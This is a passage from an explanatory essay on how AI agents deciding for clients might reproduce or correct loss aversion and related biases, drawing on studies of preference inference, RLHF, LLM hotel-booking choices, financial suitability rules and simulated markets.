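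When BIT took the chatbot away and asked two similar questions, participants who had used it were no less biased than the others. They had probably followed its advice without learning a rule they could apply themselves. That is fine for someone who will always have the chatbot, as long as its advice is right.

### A client who refuses the coin flip

An agent that makes the decision itself can't rely on the client to reject a bad suggestion. For example, it might manage money for someone who has refused an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100, and the same offer might come up again while the client is away.

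If the offer comes only once, the agent should probably refuse. It already has the client's answer to this question, and following that answer costs only $25 on average.

If the offer will come up a hundred times, accepting every time gains $2,500 on average, with less than a 2% chance of losing money overall. The earlier refusal no longer settles whether the agent should accept, because a person with the 1992 parameters refuses one flip but accepts four together if they add up the results. An agent that applied the client's λ to each flip separately would reproduce the client's loss aversion, but the client may never have wanted each bet judged alone.

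The agent could still obey and refuse all hundred bets. The client may have reasons they didn't mention, such as a past gambling problem, a religious objection to betting or a rent payment due next week. Obeying also makes the agent predictable. But it turns the client's answer about one bet into a policy that costs $2,500, and the client may not know they have this policy.

The agent could instead override the client and accept the bet. If the client cares about money and misjudges how bad losses will feel, this gives them more of what they want. However, half of clients would see a $100 loss on the first flip, from a bet they had explicitly refused. Some would close the account at once and miss the later gains. An agent that may overrule a client whenever it detects a bias also has a great deal of freedom, since it decides what counts as a bias.

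When there is time, the agent can avoid both problems by explaining the choice and asking the user. This would probably work here, because almost everyone in Rabin and Weizsäcker's experiments stopped choosing the worse pair of bets once they saw the combined results. What the agent shows the user will influence the answer. "You will probably lose about half of these bets" and "you have a 98% chance of not losing money overall" are both true of the hundred flips, so a fair explanation needs both. Timing also matters, because asking before each flip would present every bet as a separate decision, which is the habit that caused the problem.

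The agent should ask the client once to approve a policy. The client might agree to accept any 50-50 bet where the possible gain is at least one and a half times the possible loss and the loss is at most $100. The agent and client should also agree on when to stop. If the account starts with only $500, there is about a one-in-five chance that during the hundred flips the balance will fall below the $100 needed to cover the next loss. A client who can't add money would then miss the remaining flips, and one who needs the $500 for something else shouldn't take the bets.

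A policy won't cover everything, and the client may want to abandon it after a bad week. The agent should remind them that the policy allowed for bad weeks, then let them abandon it unless they have asked the agent to hold them to it. For repeated decisions, this approach seems better than the other three options because it corrects how the client adds up the bets while letting them decide how much risk to take.

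*Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) sets out a formal version of such an agreement for a client whose wealth manager uses AI. It specifies the constraints, the minimum acceptable outcomes and the weights on competing goals, and accounts for what the client gives up as a result of these choices. It also distinguishes three points at which the agent can depart from the client's wishes. In the coin-flip case, the client might not disclose that the rent is due, the manager might translate "I hate losing money" into a rule against every bet that could lose, or the agent might execute a sensible rule badly and keep betting below the agreed minimum. The framework is supported by worked examples and simulations, so nobody yet knows whether it helps real clients.

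### What a refusal says about the client's preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an agent can't work out a client's preferences from the client's choices alone, however many it sees. This makes it harder for the agent to decide whether to reproduce or correct these patterns.

They describe a person by two things. The reward function R says how much the person values each outcome. The planner p is whatever turns those values into behavior, including all of the person's biases. Together they produce the person's policy π, which is a complete list of what they would do in every situation:

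p(R) = π

An observer sees only π and must work backwards to R. But for any reward function at all, some planner would turn it into exactly the observed behavior. Here are four explanations of the client who turns down the coin flip:

| What the client values | How the client chooses | What would serve them |
|---|---|---|
| money, with losses counting 2.25 times as much | correctly | refusing the flip |
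| money, with losses and gains counting equally | gives losses 2.25 times their real weight | accepting the flip |
| nothing | out of fixed habit | anything |
| the exact opposite of the client in the top row | always picks what they value least | accepting the flip, and much worse bets |

All four clients would behave identically in every possible situation, so collecting more choices can't help. Yet an agent that works from the wrong row could do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the agent does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its regret at least half as large as the worst possible regret. (Regret is the gap between what the agent achieves and the best it could have achieved.)

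The explanations in the bottom two rows look silly, and scientists usually dismiss silly explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. "This person values nothing and just behaves like this" needs little more than a description of the behavior. The bottom row's explanation only adds two minus signs to the top row's, so the two are almost equally simple.

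They also argue that a sensible account of a person is complex, because it must include how strong each bias is and when it appears. This claim is a conjecture supported by examples. The proofs apply only to programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, because the length of a program depends on the language.

People nevertheless judge one another's mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable. An agent needs such assumptions too, and it can't get them from watching choices. For the coin-flip client, one assumption might be that refusing was a mistake if the client reverses the decision after seeing the combined results. This would often separate the top two rows, but it isn't fully reliable. In a 1974 experiment that Armstrong and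 Mindermann cite, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side.

Developers face the same problem when they train models on human feedback. The usual method assumes that the better an answer is, the more likely people are to prefer it. A single number, β, represents how reliably they choose the better answer, much like the decisiveness parameter in the lottery studies. This treats mistakes as random noise that averages out with enough data, but loss aversion doesn't average out because it always biases choices in the same direction.

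*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) therefore drops the fixed β. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) A language model checks the feedback for signs of bias, and the training program reinterprets the affected judgments. This improved what the reward model learned even when bias detection was imperfect. The paper acknowledges that overruling what people said risks paternalism. Its defense is that it does so only where long-running experiments have shown people to be less rational. This defense is stronger for a framing effect than for loss aversion, which may be a real preference.

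Biased choices can even be informative. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Chan et al. in which human irrationality helped to reveal preferences when the researchers modeled it correctly. If someone makes more mistakes when two options are close in value, their choices can show how close the options are, while perfect choices would show only which is better. But Armstrong and Mindermann's proof means that a developer can't tell from behavior alone whether the bias has been modeled correctly.

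### Showing and telling

A client can also describe their preferences in words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared an AI agent that worked from a person's past choices with one that worked from what the person said they wanted, and measured how often each agent's choice matched the person's own. For about three-quarters of participants, the agent with past choices matched at least as often. Its advantage was larger for people who showed more of the effects that behavioral economists study.

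This may be because people find it hard to describe their own biases. But the scoring also favors imitation. If a client refuses a coin flip by mistake, an agent that refuses it too counts as a success. The result shows how to build an agent that chooses as the client would, but not whether the client would be happy with the outcome.

Participants also had to pick one of the agents to decide for them, and 82% picked one they expected to do at least as well as the other. Those expectations were often wrong. People who chose the agent that worked from their statements thought, on average, that it was better than the other agent, but it was worse. A client's trust in an agent is therefore weak evidence that it represents them well.

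### What a travel assistant will pay for a view

An agent that has to choose without knowing the client still implicitly puts a price on each feature of the options. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) measured these prices in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* by asking models to book hotel rooms. They told each model that a user relied on it to make every decision, and gave it 240 pairs of rooms. The rooms differed in view, floor, minibar, cancellation terms and a few other features, and cost from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night.

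The researchers used each model's choices to estimate how much weight it gave to each feature and to the price. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight on price gives the willingness to pay, which is how many extra dollars the model would spend to get that feature. The last column has estimates for people, from a 2015 study of guests at a hotel in Hong Kong.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
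|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor view | HK$511 | HK$116 | HK$264 | HK$771 |
| Access to the hotel club | HK$1,874 | HK$1,349 | HK$849 | HK$437 |
| Free cancellation | HK$1,616 | HK$712 | HK$439 | HK$122 |
| Better minibar | HK$325 | HK$304 | HK$165 | HK$226 |

The models paid less than the guests for a view and much more for club access and free cancellation. Room prices differed by at most HK$1,600, so between two otherwise identical rooms, Llama would choose the one with club access at any price difference in that range. Reusens and colleagues don't treat the guests' figures as correct answers, and another traveler might want club access more than a view. But a client who hadn't mentioned club access would be surprised to have paid extra for it.

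The club's description mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails. When the researchers cut those details, Llama's willingness to pay fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. The model introduces this bias without any client asking for it, and a hotel could exploit it by writing longer descriptions.

When told about the user, the models turned a general description into an extreme rule, which changed their willingness to pay enormously. For a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, Gemini always took the cheaper room. It would have given up the view, the club and free cancellation together to save HK$400, the smallest price difference in the experiment. For a business traveler who wanted a comfortable stay and whose company was paying for everything, Gemini's willingness to pay for the club was HK$92,562. The figure is so high because the calculation divides by the weight on price, and a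 model can reasonably give price almost no weight when the company is paying.

Past choices had a similar effect. After three examples in which the user took the more expensive room, the models were willing to pay between 6 and 10 times as much for the club as before. When Gemini saw three such examples as well as the description of the business traveler, its choices implied that it preferred higher prices for their own sake. The examples fit a client who enjoys spending, but also one who loves comfort or one whose employer pays. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the same difficulty, which a person would resolve by assuming that hardly anyone wants to pay more for the same room.

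### Suitability rules and trading accounts

Financial regulators long ago settled a version of this question for human advisers. Under MiFID II, the European Union's 2014 directive on investment services, a firm that gives advice or manages a portfolio must ask about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation and investment goals. Its recommendations must suit the client's tolerance for risk and ability to bear losses. American rules also require brokers to consider a customer's risk tolerance, age, time horizon and need for ready cash, among other things.

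The European rule treats willingness to bear losses separately from ability to bear them, which helps with the coin-flip client. A wealthy client who hates losing money has a high ability to bear losses but a low tolerance for them, and an adviser can't use the wealth to justify overriding the dislike. The rule doesn't specify whether the dislike is a bias, or whether to measure tolerance one bet at a time or over a whole portfolio, and the right advice for this client depends on which measure is used.

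These duties fall on firms that advise or manage. A broker that only carries out orders usually has lighter duties, and it isn't obvious which category an AI agent falls into when the customer supplies it. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* notes that the trading platform Robinhood now lets customers authorize AI agents to trade for them through dedicated accounts, so the question already matters in practice.

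A dedicated account is a sensible use of mental accounting because it limits how much an agent can lose, but it can also make the agent too cautious. Suppose an agent decides by the logarithm of wealth and is told only about the $250 in its account. It will refuse the coin flip, because 400 × 150 is less than 250². If it were also told about the client's $50,000 in savings, it would accept. The limit can stay the same, but the agent should be told that the client has money outside the account.

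In Marks and Vollberg's paper, developers face a choice between three unsatisfactory options. An agent that maximizes expected value is rational by the usual standard but "psychologically misaligned" with clients who mind losses more than they enjoy gains. An agent that uses its own ratings of gains and losses is biased towards gains, which neither theory nor most clients would support. An agent that follows the client's preferences won't choose rationally.

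The last of these is too pessimistic. Following a client's framing effects would be irrational, since the client would probably disown them. But an agent can give losses extra weight and still be consistent, if it applies the weight to the client's total result and doesn't change its choices when the wording changes. The objection to maximizing expected value is stronger for large stakes than for small ones. Across a hundred small bets, a loss-averse client who sees the totals and a client who cares only about expected value will usually want the same thing.

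### Changing a model's choices with prompts and training

The easiest way for developers to make a model reproduce or correct these patterns is to add a sentence to the prompt. Bini and colleagues told their twelve models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility. The share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on questions about preferences and by 3.3 points on questions about beliefs. Telling the models to act as ordinary retail investors lowered that share by 3.9 points on preferences. These effects are small, given that the leading models gave human-like answers to many of the preference questions more than half the time.

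More detailed help, in the form of a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility, made no difference on the three questions about prospect theory. When the researchers replaced the procedure with a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 findings and told the models to avoid the mistakes it described, rational answers fell by about 29 points and human-like ones rose by about 20.

Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload. Another explanation is that the summary described what people usually choose, and the models repeated those choices despite the warning. That would fit Bose's finding that naming the framing experiment made a model's framing effect much larger. Either way, describing a bias to a model can be a bad way to remove it. Models newer than these twelve may follow such instructions better. In the slot-machine study, an explicit instruction about expected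 value did reduce bankruptcies in the models that went bankrupt most often.

Training can instead teach a model to respect different clients' attitudes to risk. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu and colleagues began with 400 invented people, each described in a paragraph. Two small models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, labeled each person as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. The researchers then used direct preference optimization to train the models to prefer statements that matched the label, such as one about the thrill of risky bets for a risk-loving person.

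To test the result, they had the models choose between gambles and sure amounts on behalf of new fictional people, and fitted prospect theory to the choices. The parameters moved in the right direction. For people described as cautious about both gains and losses, Llama's λ rose from 0.32 to 0.55 and OLMo's from 1.03 to 1.09.

These values are still far too low for a cautious person, and λ isn't the only parameter that changed. Together, the average parameters determine how large a prize each model would require to accept an even chance of losing $100 on a cautious client's behalf. The students of 1992 required $202. For Llama, the required prize rose from about $36 to $44 after training, so it would still accept a bet for this client that loses money on average. For OLMo, it stayed at about $99 because the curve for losses became flatter and canceled out the higher λ.

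The labels are a bigger worry than the size of the effect. Llama inferred attitudes to risk from the descriptions, without answers from real people, and labeled 94.5% of the women risk-averse but only 24.5% of the men. Liu and colleagues take this as a good sign because studies find that women are more cautious on average. But the average difference between men and women is far smaller than that, and an agent trained on such labels would treat a woman who likes risk as if she didn't. A client's own answers would make much better training data.

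### Deciding for an institution

The main defense of loss aversion in people is that losses hurt, which doesn't apply to a company because it doesn't feel disappointment. A large firm also makes many small bets, so its overall result will usually be close to the expected value. When a manager turns down good projects for fear of being blamed if one fails, the owners lose money because of the manager's preferences. An agent that works for the firm should correct this habit. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* gives the manager and the client separate measures of success for this sort of reason. It should be visible when an agent's caution only protects the manager's job.

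Some institutions have good reasons to treat losses differently from gains, or to keep money in separate accounts. A bank that falls below its minimum capital can lose its independence, while one that rises above it by the same amount just has a little more capital. A charity that accepts a donation for a new roof usually can't spend it on salaries. Departmental budgets let an organization hold someone responsible for overspending. An agent should respect limits like these, but it doesn't need to be loss-averse in general to do so. The bank's agent can be strict about the capital requirement and still accept small favorable bets when the bank is well above it.

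Institutions also affect each other, so a choice that is sensible for one agent may be harmful if thousands make it. Ouyang and Sui studied this in their simulated stock markets, where each share was worth 14. They added an instruction to every agent's prompt that either strengthened or suppressed one of twenty habits of thought. The table shows some of the results, which appear to be average prices. Without an added instruction, the figure was 16.96.

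| Habit | Strengthened | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Following price trends | 22.28 | 15.44 |
| Believing that old ways of valuing shares no longer apply | 22.53 | 14.91 |
| Extrapolating from past prices | 20.15 | 14.73 |
| Selling winners and keeping losers | 15.22 | 16.45 |
| Loss aversion | 14.09 | 16.80 |

Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require instructions like these in trading agents to prevent bubbles. Suppressing trend-following and extrapolation brought prices closer to the true value. But the instruction against trend-following also told agents to prioritize the share's constant true value, and the experimenters had already explained how to calculate it. In a real market nobody knows that value, so agents given the same instruction would have much less information to act on.

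By contrast, suppressing loss aversion had no significant effect, while strengthening it brought the price almost exactly to 14, probably because loss-averse agents are reluctant to buy overpriced shares in the hope of reselling them. Loss aversion may therefore make a market more stable even though it costs individuals money on small bets, and a regulator that tried to remove every known bias could do some harm. Because every agent in a market received the same instruction, the experiment doesn't show how a loss-averse agent would do against competitors that aren't loss-averse, which a pension fund would want to know before making its own agent more cautious.
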